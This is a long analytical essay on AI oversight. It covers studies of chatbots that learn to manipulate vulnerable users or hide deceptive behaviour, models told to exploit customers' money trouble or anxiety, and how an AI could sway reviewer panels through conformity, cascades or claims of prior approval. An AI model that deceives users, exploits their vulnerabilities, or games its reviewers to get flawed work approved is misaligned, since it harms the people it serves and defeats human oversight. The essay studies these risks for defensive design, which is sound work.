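Two attempts to fix the problem had limited success. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when up to 75% of the training data was safety data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but it backfired in a setting where the chatbot made bookings with a faulty tool. Instead of learning to lie that a booking had succeeded, as it had without the filter, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

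Standard tests also didn't detect the targeting. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. A benchmark score is an average, and these benchmarks didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour.

The experiment shows what training can do when some users reward harmful replies, but it does not measure how many real users do so. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions for the simulated users and acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. They argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real people give such feedback.

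### Evidence from newer models

Data from real users has since made that assumption more plausible. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, these potentially harmful conversations got a larger share of thumbs up than average.

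Conversations in which people seemed to regret acting on the chatbot's advice got fewer thumbs up than average, but those in which people seemed to have adopted false beliefs still got more than average, presumably because those people didn't know the beliefs were false. Sharma and colleagues didn't compare ratings from vulnerable and other users, so these results don't show that vulnerable people's feedback is easier to exploit.

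They also tested a model that predicts which replies people prefer, of the kind developers use as a training reward. On 360 prompts designed to invite harmful replies, choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common harmful replies were. This is better than the simulated ratings in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, which encouraged harm, but it gives vulnerable users little protection.

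A system may also target vulnerable people without learning to do so from their feedback. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models as customer-service assistants. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then gave it a hidden instruction to promote the other one. In one example, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model had always recommended the refund. Under the new instruction, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

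Each customer's message contained one sentence about their situation, and a matching message said the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." The researchers measured how much more the models used that sentence as leverage when they had the hidden goal, then subtracted the increase for the matching message. The table shows the results for the nine open-source models.

| What the customer disclosed | Extra exploitation, in percentage points |
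|---|---|
| Shortage of money | 10.4 |
| Anxiety | 6.7 |
| Nobody to talk to | No effect |
| Little knowledge of the subject | −3.4 |

Twelve of the 15 models exploited customers' anxiety or money trouble. The figures rose to 15.8 for money trouble and 11.6 for anxiety when the nine open-source models were promised points for success and told to consider what the customer wanted and feared. But GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the hidden goal, and GPT-5.4-mini exploited customers less when they were short of money.

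These figures describe what the assistants wrote, and nobody measured whether real customers would have followed the advice. Jiang and colleagues cite *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study of 10,101 people, which found that a model's tendency to manipulate doesn't reliably predict how well it manipulates.

### How many users are in crisis?

A small percentage of users can be a very large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what percentage of ChatGPT's users show signs of a crisis or of heavy dependence in a given week. The company later reported more than 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The last column of the table applies the earlier percentages to this number, assuming that they stayed the same.

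| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | about 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | about 1.35 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 1.35 million |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare events can change the estimates significantly.

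Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025. That figure counts conversations rather than people and covers a wider range of problems than OpenAI's, so the two aren't directly comparable.

Averages also hide differences between topics. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential for the kinds of harm they studied in about 8% of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so it lowered the overall rate.

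People in distress may also be more likely than others to ask a chatbot for help. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a journal article which found that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for help with their mental health. Among users with severe psychological distress, almost half had.

Newer models seem to handle these conversations better. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, newer models followed the company's safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. It also mentions outside research that found improvements. But the 99% figure doesn't show whether the remaining failures are spread evenly or fall mostly on one kind of user.

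### Who is susceptible, and when?

There is much less evidence about which people are easiest to manipulate. The closest comes from Sharma and colleagues, who rated four factors in each conversation: the user's vulnerability, dependence on the chatbot, emotional attachment to it, and tendency to treat it as an authority. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, signs of actual harm were more common when any of these factors was more severe. The association was strongest for attachment and for treating the chatbot as an authority.

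These are correlations, and the chatbot may have helped cause some of the factors, such as attachment, which can grow out of the conversations. The result still suggests that a person's relationship with the system could matter at least as much as their circumstances.

Evidence on tailoring messages to individuals is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite one experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive when it had personal information about its opponent, and another in which personalised messages worked better than generic ones. In a third study they cite, tailoring political messages to their readers added little to their persuasiveness. If most people respond to the same arguments, a model of the typical person may be adequate for political persuasion, even though it fails for users in crisis.

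A medical history may not identify everyone at risk either. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) notes anecdotal reports of delusions linked to chatbots in people with no previous mental health condition. These reports can't show how common such delusions are or whether chatbots caused them.

Susceptibility can also be temporary. The anxious customers in Jiang and colleagues' experiment were anxious about one decision, and Sharma and colleagues define vulnerability largely by circumstances such as a crisis, isolation or a major life change. An essay on the Oxford University Press blog (2024) asks what people are vulnerable to, in which contexts and towards whom. Those questions fit the evidence better than a fixed list of vulnerable people.

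Suppose every user is susceptible to flattery on 2% of days, instead of 2% of users always being susceptible. The average gain from flattery is the same, but a list of vulnerable users would be useless. If the days are independent, a daily user has about a 45% chance of at least one susceptible day in a month. OpenAI's weekly percentages likewise don't show how many people go through a crisis over a year.

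As with habit, a diagram of a temporary condition needs a node for the user's state at each step. A system that can only observe that state might wait until the user is having a bad day. A system that can also affect it, perhaps by keeping the user up late or discouraging them from seeing friends, may have an incentive to make them vulnerable.

### The EU's list of vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies if the system's objective or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act's prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

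A company couldn't rely on a diagram showing that its system had no incentive to exploit anyone, because the effect alone can be enough. The requirement of significant harm is harder to meet. An airline customer's loss of $270 from taking a voucher might not meet it, even if the same tactic works on thousands of people.

The table compares the Act's categories with the evidence. The last column is an interpretation of the wording, and a court could disagree.

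| Characteristic | Evidence of targeting or harm | On the EU's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of money | Exploited by most models that Jiang and colleagues tested | Probably, as an economic situation |
| Temporary anxiety | Exploited by most models that Jiang and colleagues tested | Not by itself |
| Nobody to talk to | No effect in the same experiment | Possibly, as a social situation |
| Gullible or dependent personality | Targeted in the simulation by Williams and colleagues | No |
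| Attachment or deference to the chatbot | Linked to signs of harm by Sharma and colleagues | No |
| Age | Not tested in any of these studies | Yes |

The law and the evidence agree most clearly on financial vulnerability. The lack of evidence on age is no reason to drop age from the list, since lawmakers can protect children and older people on other grounds. The larger gap between the law and the evidence concerns temporary states, personality and a person's relationship with the system. An earlier draft of the ban mentioned known or predicted personality traits, but the final text does not.

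Other rules may cover some of what the list omits. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain manipulative and deceptive techniques whoever the target is, though it also requires significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that EU data protection and platform laws already regulate manipulation that uses personal data or happens on online platforms.

### The data that protects also identifies

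A company has to recognise vulnerable users to protect them, but a system could use the same information to exploit them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for models that learn what each person wants, but acknowledges that a model with detailed information about someone's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could be unusually good at manipulating them.

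A chatbot may have information that nobody else has. Hawaii Public Radio's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman who died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in a chatbot for months. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist didn't know how serious her condition was. A system that recognised the danger might be the only one able to alert somebody. OpenAI already sends safety notifications to parents of teenage users, and in February 2026 it announced a similar feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact.

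Protecting users requires more accurate information than exploiting them does. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 0.15% of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Only about 12% of the people it flags would show those signs. OpenAI compares this problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Alerting a relative on such weak evidence would often be intrusive and could do harm.

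The flattering chatbot can act on much weaker evidence. If it gains 0.6 when a user is susceptible and loses 0.01 when the user is not, it gains on average from flattering anyone whose chance of being susceptible exceeds about 1.6%. A cue that is right 12% of the time is therefore more than enough for the chatbot to gain from exploiting someone, though it would be a poor basis for calling that person's family.

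Designers could hide users' profiles from the chatbot and let a separate safety system see them. This would remove the easiest cues, but the chatbot in the experiment by Williams and colleagues could still learn a good deal from the conversation. A chatbot also needs to notice distress to respond well to it, so designers can't solve the problem by making the chatbot treat everyone alike.

Switching the source of the reward to paid annotators is more promising. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its reply, so it can't tailor a tactic to that person's weaknesses. Tactics that work on annotators in general can still earn it reward, but it loses the extra reward from singling out the few who are susceptible.

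Analysts can also look for targeting without collecting data on real vulnerable people. They can send a system pairs of invented messages that differ in one sentence, as Jiang and colleagues did, and report the results for each type of user separately. This works only for the types they think to include. Jiang and colleagues trained software to detect exploitation of three kinds of disclosure and tested it on the fourth. It scored 73% on a scale where guessing gives 50%, compared with 84% when it was trained on all four.

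## Do several overseers close the gaps one leaves?

An organisation that doubts one reviewer can appoint several and hope that they catch each other's mistakes. If three reviewers each judge a report correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the second and third reviewers both copy the first in 30% of cases, the figure falls to 86.7%.

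The loss looks small, but it grows once an AI system can influence the first reviewer. Suppose the system can make sure that the first reviewer approves a flawed report, perhaps by writing in a style the reviewer trusts. The table shows how often the flawed report would win a majority.

| | Reviewers judge independently | Others copy the first in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| System influences nobody | 10.4% | 13.3% |
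| System wins over the first reviewer | 36.0% | 55.2% |

Copying raises the failure rate by about 3 percentage points if the system influences nobody, but by about 19 if it wins over the first reviewer.

A diagram with a single "overseer" node can't show one reviewer's verdict influencing the next. An analyst who fitted that node to past approvals would see a panel that misses 13.3% of flaws instead of 10.4%, which looks like a slightly less careful overseer.

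### Diagrams with several decision-makers

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) introduced diagrams in which every decision and utility node belongs to a particular agent, so each reviewer can have a separate decision. An arrow from the first verdict to the second reviewer's decision means the second reviewer sees the verdict before deciding. Leaving that arrow out represents a blind review.

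Koller and Milch's main example involves Alice, who would like to poison her neighbour Bob's tree because it blocks her view. Bob can see whether the tree is sick and can call a tree doctor. Alice can't work out whether poisoning the tree is worthwhile without knowing when Bob would call the doctor, so her decision "strategically relies" on his. Bob's decision doesn't rely on hers, because he only needs to know whether the tree is sick. Koller and Milch give a graphical test for such reliance. As with the path test, a positive result means only that some model with the same graph has the dependence.

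A reviewer who sees a colleague's decision may still have to rely on assumptions about how the colleague decides. If the colleague approved something, the reviewer needs to know whether the colleague approves everything. Similarly, a card player who sees an opponent bet still needs to know how the opponent decides when to bet.

An analyst can still use the single-decision path test by holding each reviewer's rule fixed, but reviewers may change their rules when the procedure changes. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extended the diagrams so that an analyst can ask what would happen if every agent adapted to a change. For example, the analyst could ask whether the second reviewer would read more carefully if the organisation hid the first verdict.

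Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward point out in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* that the standard diagrams can't in general represent agents who hold different beliefs about the game or about each other's beliefs. This limit matters for oversight because a second reviewer may wrongly assume that the first one read the report.

### Agreeing with the group

The diagram shows only the links an analyst draws, and psychologists and economists have found several that are easy to miss. The best known is conformity. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched another in length. Each participant answered after hearing several others, who were secretly working for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. When they did, participants gave a wrong answer 36.8% of the time.

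The effect has replicated well. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%. In the paper's own experiment, with 210 people in Switzerland, the rate was 33%, and it fell to 25% when participants were paid for correct answers. On political questions, where no answer is simply correct, 38% of responses conformed.

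These figures also show a good deal of independence. *Manufacturing Pessimism* criticizes accounts of Asch's work for rarely mentioning that about 68% of responses to a mistaken majority were independent, or that some participants never conformed.

Paying reviewers to be right may not protect them from conformity when the work is hard to judge. In one experiment that Franzen and Mader describe, payment roughly halved conformity on an easy task but increased it on a difficult one. The study was small and others disagree with it, but the result makes sense, because someone who badly wants the right answer and can't see it has good reason to trust the majority. Reviewers may be in that position, since a subtle flaw in a long report is much harder to see than the length of a line.

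In the diagram, conformity adds an arrow from colleagues' announced verdicts to the verdict a reviewer states, so a reviewer may privately think the report is flawed and still approve it.

### Obeying a superior

Pressure can also come from one person with authority. In the best-known version of Milgram's obedience experiments, 65% of participants kept giving supposed electric shocks up to an apparently lethal 450 volts, according to *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*. But Milgram ran 24 versions, and a clear majority reached 450 volts in only some of them.

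Ethical rules now prevent a full replication of Milgram's obedience experiments. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) used a shortened procedure that stopped at 150 volts. Of 40 people who only tested the learner, 90% went that far, compared with 77.5% of 40 who had first taught the learner. The difference was not statistically significant, and the procedure can't show how many would have continued to 450 volts.

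Researchers still disagree about why people obey. Milgram thought that people under authority stop feeling fully responsible for what they do. A rival theory is that Milgram's participants cooperated because they identified with the scientific project. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, found support for this in two online studies but not in a third. Another explanation is that people dread confronting the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski report an analysis in which an average of about 11% of people completed the procedure when they could stop without a direct confrontation, compared with about 55% when they couldn't.

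That last explanation is the most useful for designing oversight, because it suggests letting reviewers reject work without having to face the manager who wants it approved. But asking someone to sign an approval is very different from asking them to give an electric shock, so the percentages don't carry over.

If reviewers obey their superior, the incentive diagram needs an arrow from the superior's wishes to each reviewer's approval. A system that convinces one manager may then gain the approval of everyone who reports to that manager, whatever they think of the work.

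### Following other people's verdicts

Reviewers can all make the same mistake without any pressure. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even to perfectly rational people who decide one after another. In an informational cascade, each person has good reason to follow earlier decisions regardless of their own evidence.

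Suppose a report is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and each reviewer's own reading of it is right 80% of the time. Reviewers see earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them, and they toss a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced. In the following sequence, the report is flawed and only Ann misreads it.

| Reviewer | Own reading | Evidence from earlier verdicts | Estimated chance that the report is sound | Verdict |
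|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Sound | None | 80% | Approve |
| Bob | Flawed | Ann read it as sound | 50% | Approve, after a coin toss |
| Carol | Flawed | Ann read it as sound, and Bob probably did | 60% | Approve |
| Dan | Flawed | Same as Carol's | 60% | Approve |

Carol would have approved the report whatever her own reading of it was, so Dan learns nothing new from her verdict. Everyone after Dan is in the same position. All four reviewers approve the report, even though three of them read it as flawed.

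If each reviewer's reading is 80% accurate, the formula in the 1992 paper implies that a long line of reviewers settles on the wrong verdict 14.3% of the time. A majority vote of 11 independent reviewers would be wrong only about 1.2% of the time. Cascades are also easy to manipulate. If the system could secure Ann's approval of a flawed report without the others knowing, the chance of a wrong cascade would rise from 14.3% to about 66%.

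*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes field experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own information. The paper also explains that such cascades break easily because the people in them are close to undecided, so a little new evidence can change their minds. If reviewers could see one another's evidence as well as their verdicts, a long enough sequence of reviewers would settle on the right answer.

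In a cascade, one reviewer's verdict influences what the next reviewer believes. A secret ballot would help a reviewer who is afraid to disagree, but it wouldn't help Carol if she already knew how Ann and Bob had voted.

### Leaving it to someone else

A reviewer may also work less hard just because someone else is checking too. Psychologists call this social loafing, and it seems to happen because responsibility spreads across the group. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes two aviation studies in which pairs of people noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In a study of a simulated chemical plant, people with a partner checked so much less that the pair's total showed no detectable increase over one person working alone.

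Cymek then tested inspections done one after the other. Participants searched images for rare targets, a task modelled on reading mammograms. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs. When the second inspector couldn't see the first inspector's marks, neither inspector showed signs of loafing. When the second inspector could see the marks, they spent significantly less time searching. Pairs still found more targets than individuals in both experiments, so loafing reduced the benefit of a second inspector but didn't eliminate it.

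The groups were small, so the first experiment could have missed modest loafing. But the results fit two earlier experiments on chemical quality control, in which second checkers also reduced their effort only when they could see the first checker's ratings.

Here the extra arrow runs from what a reviewer believes about colleagues' checks to the reviewer's own effort. An AI system could exploit this by truthfully stating at the top of a report that the security team has already approved it, which might be enough to make the next reader skim.

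### Denial that spreads

The wishful thinking that can distort one overseer's beliefs can also spread through a group. In the economist Roland Bénabou's model of groupthink, denial spreads when one person's refusal to face bad news makes the outcome worse for the others, because the truth then becomes more painful for them to accept.

Under the formula from Caplin and Leahy's model of wishful thinking, an overseer who gains 1 from a safe system and nothing from a dangerous one will believe the chance of safety is about 80% when the evidence supports 60%. Suppose that colleagues who deny the danger also fail to prepare for it, so the overseer now loses 1 if the system is dangerous. The gap between the two outcomes doubles, and the overseer believes the chance of safety is about 92% on the same evidence.

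This adds an arrow from one reviewer's beliefs, through what that reviewer does or doesn't do, to another reviewer's stake in the outcome. Separate offices and secret ballots wouldn't remove it. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than for conformity, because none of the experiments on lines, shocks or inspections tested it.

### AI systems in the group

Some members of a group may now be AI systems. Evidence on whether people conform to machines was mixed even before language models. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one robot version of Asch's experiment that found no significant conformity and another that did.

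In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people discuss two topics with three GPT-4o agents. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one opposed and two agreed. In a third, one agent opposed the participant at first, and the other two joined it partway through.

On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and least when only one did. When the agents changed sides one by one, people's confidence rose later but the increase lasted, perhaps because each switch felt like more evidence. Effects on questions of value were smaller and less consistent.

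Lee and Lee attribute the difference to the pattern of agreement, regardless of what the agents said. That is hard to establish from this design, because three opponents also made more opposing arguments than one. But when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and held more firmly to their original view.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested whether a panel of AI advisers made people more accurate. They asked 348 people in Japan to make 50 predictions each about income, reoffending or dating. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AI models, and then answered again. Each model was right 70% of the time.

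Three advisers improved accuracy on two of the three tasks. On the income task, people with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with one. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

People were more likely to accept advice when it was unanimous, whether it was correct or mistaken. The table shows how often people with three advisers kept a correct first answer when two or all three advisers were wrong.

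| Task | Advisers disagreed with each other | Advisers were unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 60% | 21% |
| Reoffending | 75% | 42% |
| Dating | 65% | 32% |

One dissenting model therefore helped even though it was outvoted. But when five advisers disagreed more, splitting three to two, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

AI systems can also influence a group as members of it. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents met in random pairs over 40 rounds and tried to agree on a description of an abstract shape. When agents made up 12.5% of the group, the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in all-human groups. When agents made up a third, the descriptions were 23% less alike. At 75%, agreement recovered, but the group had adopted the agents' way of describing the shape, for example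 by listing triangles and squares where people had called it a sitting rabbit.

The game had no right answer, so greater agreement wasn't necessarily an improvement. The game is relevant to oversight because a group can reach a strong consensus that mostly reflects its AI members. Even when agents made up a third of the group, they contributed 61% of the words in the final descriptions.

An AI system that summarises a group's discussion would influence people differently, because every member would receive the same output. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that merging several people's positions into one recommendation can hide whose priorities won. In a diagram, the summary would be a common cause of all the later verdicts, so reviewers who never spoke to each other could still make the same mistake.

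### When a second check works

Hospitals have long asked two nurses to check certain medicines. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children. The nurses nearly always followed the double-checking rule. But *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review that discusses the study, reports that only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the rest, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse's check.

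Westbrook and colleagues report that double checks of that kind were no better than a single check at reducing errors or their severity, though each took an average of 6.4 minutes. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, found that the two-signature rule had produced checks that were "performative at best". Wards lacked staff and time, and some nurses thought a second check was unnecessary for many familiar medicines.

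Voluntary double-checks by nurses were associated with fewer and less serious errors, according to a summary of the Westbrook study on pslhub, a patient safety site. Nurses may have chosen to check the doses they were unsure about, or the nurses who did extra checks may have been more careful anyway. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian hospitals, found that units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation detected errors better than units that double-checked everything. Neither result comes from a randomised trial, but both suggest saving second checks for cases where people expect to find an error.

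Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act makes a second check compulsory for AI systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under the law.

The word "separately" matters a great deal. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 20% of the false matches the system proposes. Two independent people would both confirm 4% of them, but if the second person always copied the first, the rate would stay at 20%. The rule also causes more true matches to be missed, because two independent people who each recognise 80% of them would jointly confirm only 64%. That may be a reasonable trade-off when a false match could lead to an arrest.

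Even two people who never communicate may not be independent, since both start from the match the system proposed. If, in 10% of false matches, a high similarity score misled everyone who saw it, adding more checkers couldn't bring the error rate on false matches below 10%. An organisation could reduce this risk by hiding the score, or by mixing in pairs of photographs the system had not matched.

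### Judging before discussing

The simplest way to make reviewers more independent is to have each one record a verdict, with reasons, before seeing anyone else's. This prevents cascades and removes the pressure to agree with verdicts already announced. It does less to reduce obedience if the manager will later see who voted against the project. Reviewers may also still loaf, because they know others are checking.

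Recording a reviewer's first answer doesn't protect it if the reviewer can change it later. Everyone in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment committed to an answer before seeing any advice, but on the income task they still gave up a correct answer 79% of the time when three advisers unanimously contradicted it. An organisation should keep the original verdicts and ask anyone who changes theirs what new evidence persuaded them.

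Discussion is still useful afterwards, especially for flaws that are hard to find but easy to demonstrate. If three independent reviewers each miss a flaw 20% of the time and decide by majority vote, the flawed report passes 10.4% of the time. If anyone who finds the flaw can prove it to the others, the report passes only when all three miss it, or 0.8% of the time. When nobody can prove the point, discussion is riskier, because the most senior or confident person may decide the outcome.

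Separate judgement also doesn't stop the AI system from influencing each reviewer. In the opening example, winning over one of three independent reviewers raised a flawed report's chance of approval from 10.4% to 36%. Designers can make this harder by not telling the system who will review its work, and by choosing reviewers who are unlikely to share a weakness. Several copies of one AI model would be a poor choice. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the agents' descriptions were far more alike than people's, even before any interaction.

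## Can hidden mental states be added to the diagram and measured?

An analyst who suspects that an overseer's mood matters can easily add a node and its arrows, and the path test will then flag mood. But to build a safeguard that scores reports as though mood had stayed at its baseline, the analyst must also know how strongly mood affects approval. Estimating that requires data on a state that nobody observes directly. An effect is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind, together with stated assumptions, would determine its value. Many effects that run through mental states are not identifiable, and for some of them no experiment would change that.

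### Two models that fit one experiment

Take the overseer who approves 68% of plain reports and 76% of alarming ones. The table shows two models that explain the difference.

| Model | Effect through judged quality | Effect through mood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.12 | +0.20 | +0.08 |
| B | +0.08 | 0 | +0.08 |

In model A, the overseer notices that the alarming report is less well argued but approves it because it alarmed them. In model B, the overseer thinks the alarming report is better, perhaps because it makes the stakes clearer, and mood has no effect on approval.

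If an organisation gave overseers plain or alarming reports at random, it would find a 0.08 difference in approval under either model, however many overseers took part. But if an overseer received the alarming report while their mood stayed as it would be under the plain one, approval would fall to 0.56 in model A and stay at 0.76 in model B. The system has an instrumental control incentive on mood only in model A. A path-specific objective that protects mood should therefore favour the plain report in model A and the alarming one in model B.

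If overseers rated each report's quality, a fall in the ratings would rule out model B. It wouldn't show that mood made up the difference, because flattery or a more prominent approve button could have done the same.

### What a mediation analysis assumes

Statisticians call this kind of split a mediation analysis. Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, write it as

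$$E[Y(1)-Y(0)] = E[Y(M(1),1)-Y(M(0),1)] + E[Y(M(0),1)-Y(M(0),0)]$$

Here 1 stands for the alarming report and 0 for the plain one, Y is approval, and M(0) is the overseer's mood after the plain report. The first term on the right is the indirect effect, through mood, and the second is the direct effect, through every other route, including judged quality. In model A, the indirect effect is 0.76 − 0.56 = 0.20 and the direct effect is 0.56 − 0.68 = −0.12.

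The difficult quantity is Y(M(0),1), the approval an alarming report would get from an overseer in the mood that the plain report would have produced. Nobody can observe that combination for the same person on the same occasion, so analysts rely on assumptions:

- **No hidden common causes:** nothing unmeasured affects both mood and approval. Assigning reports at random doesn't guarantee this, because nobody assigned the moods. An overseer who is having a bad week may be both easily alarmed and reluctant to approve anything.
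- **Overlap:** each mood sometimes occurs with each kind of report. The original example fails this condition, because every reader of the alarming report is alarmed and every reader of the plain one is calm.
- **Cross-world independence:** the mood an overseer would have had after the plain report carries no extra information about how they would respond to the alarming report in a given mood. No experiment can check this directly, because it concerns two situations that exclude each other.

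### When no experiment is enough

Longer interactions create a harder problem. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) worked out when experiments can recover the effects along particular paths. In one of their examples, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and both the pneumonia and the antibiotics affect survival. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia must then take its value with AZT on the direct path to survival, and its value without AZT on the path through antibiotics.

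Avin and colleagues call such a variable a "recanting witness", because it takes one value on one path and a different value on another. They prove that when one exists, no set of experiments can identify the path effect without further assumptions. Without one, experiments are enough if the noise terms are independent. AZT also causes headaches, but in their model these affect survival only through painkillers, so researchers could answer the same question about painkillers.

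*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* applies this theorem to its own safeguard. Effects within a single time step are identifiable. Over several steps, an action changes the robust part of the environment, which then affects both the reward and the delicate part. A small graph of an overseer has the same shape:

$$\text{report} \to \text{understanding} \to \text{approval}, \qquad \text{understanding} \to \text{mood} \to \text{approval}$$

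Designers who want to protect mood must count the effect of understanding on approval, except the part that passes through mood, so understanding is the recanting witness.

This example, adapted from a counterexample in the paper by Avin and colleagues, shows what goes wrong. The system can write a summary or a detailed report, and there are three equally common kinds of overseer. The table shows which version each kind would understand.

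| Kind of overseer | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| First | Detailed report only | Both |
| Second | Summary only | Summary only |
| Third | Summary only | Neither |

Overseers who understand the report are in a good mood, and the rest are irritated. Overseers who understand the report or are in a good mood always approve, and the others approve half the time. In both models, two thirds of overseers understand the summary and one third understand the detailed report, so approval is 83% for the summary and 67% for the detailed report. Even experiments that set overseers' understanding or mood directly would give the same results in both models.

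If mood is held at its value under the summary, the detailed report loses approval only from overseers who would understand neither version. Model C has no such overseers, so the detailed report scores 100%. In model D, they make up a third of overseers and withhold approval half the time, so it scores 83%. The summary scores 83% in both models. The safeguard should therefore rank the detailed report higher in model C and rank the two equally in model D, but designers can't determine which model is right from any experiment of this kind.

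Statisticians have not found a way around the theorem. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still describes these effects as generally not identifiable without stronger assumptions, and studies a substitute for them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* relies on simulation, where designers can assume the independence they need. Even an inaccurate estimate of the baseline mood can remove the incentive to change mood, but the system may then choose the wrong report.

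Avin and colleagues note an exception for linear models, where each arrow has a fixed strength: experiments can identify path effects even with a recanting witness. This exception is little help if emotion is a moderator, as it was for the anxious overseer.

### Inferring a mood from two imperfect signs

Analysts can sometimes replace a hidden state with proxies, which are observable signs of it. Treating a single proxy as the state itself gives the wrong answer. Suppose half the readers of an alarming report become alarmed and approve it 76% of the time, while the calm half approve it 56% of the time. On a questionnaire, 80% of the alarmed readers and 10% of the calm ones say they feel alarmed. Readers who say they feel alarmed approve about 74% of the time and the others about 60%, so the analyst would estimate the effect of alarm at 14 percentage points instead of 20.

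A second proxy can correct this. Kuroki and Pearl, and later Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, developed the idea to handle hidden common causes, and researchers have since extended it to hidden mediators. Suppose the analyst also records each reader's pulse, and 75% of readers with a fast pulse are alarmed, compared with 25% of those with a slow one. The analyst doesn't know these percentages and sees only the following data.

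| Readers | Say they feel alarmed | Approve |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming report, fast pulse | 62.5% | 71% |
| Alarming report, slow pulse | 27.5% | 61% |
| Plain report | 10% | 68% |

Between the first two rows, reported alarm falls by 35 points and approval by 10. Among readers of the plain report, reported alarm is another 17.5 points lower. That is half of 35, so if readers of the alarming report had been as calm as readers of the plain one, their approval should have been another 5 points lower, or 56%. This is the correct figure, and the calculation doesn't use anyone's true mood or the questionnaire's error rates.

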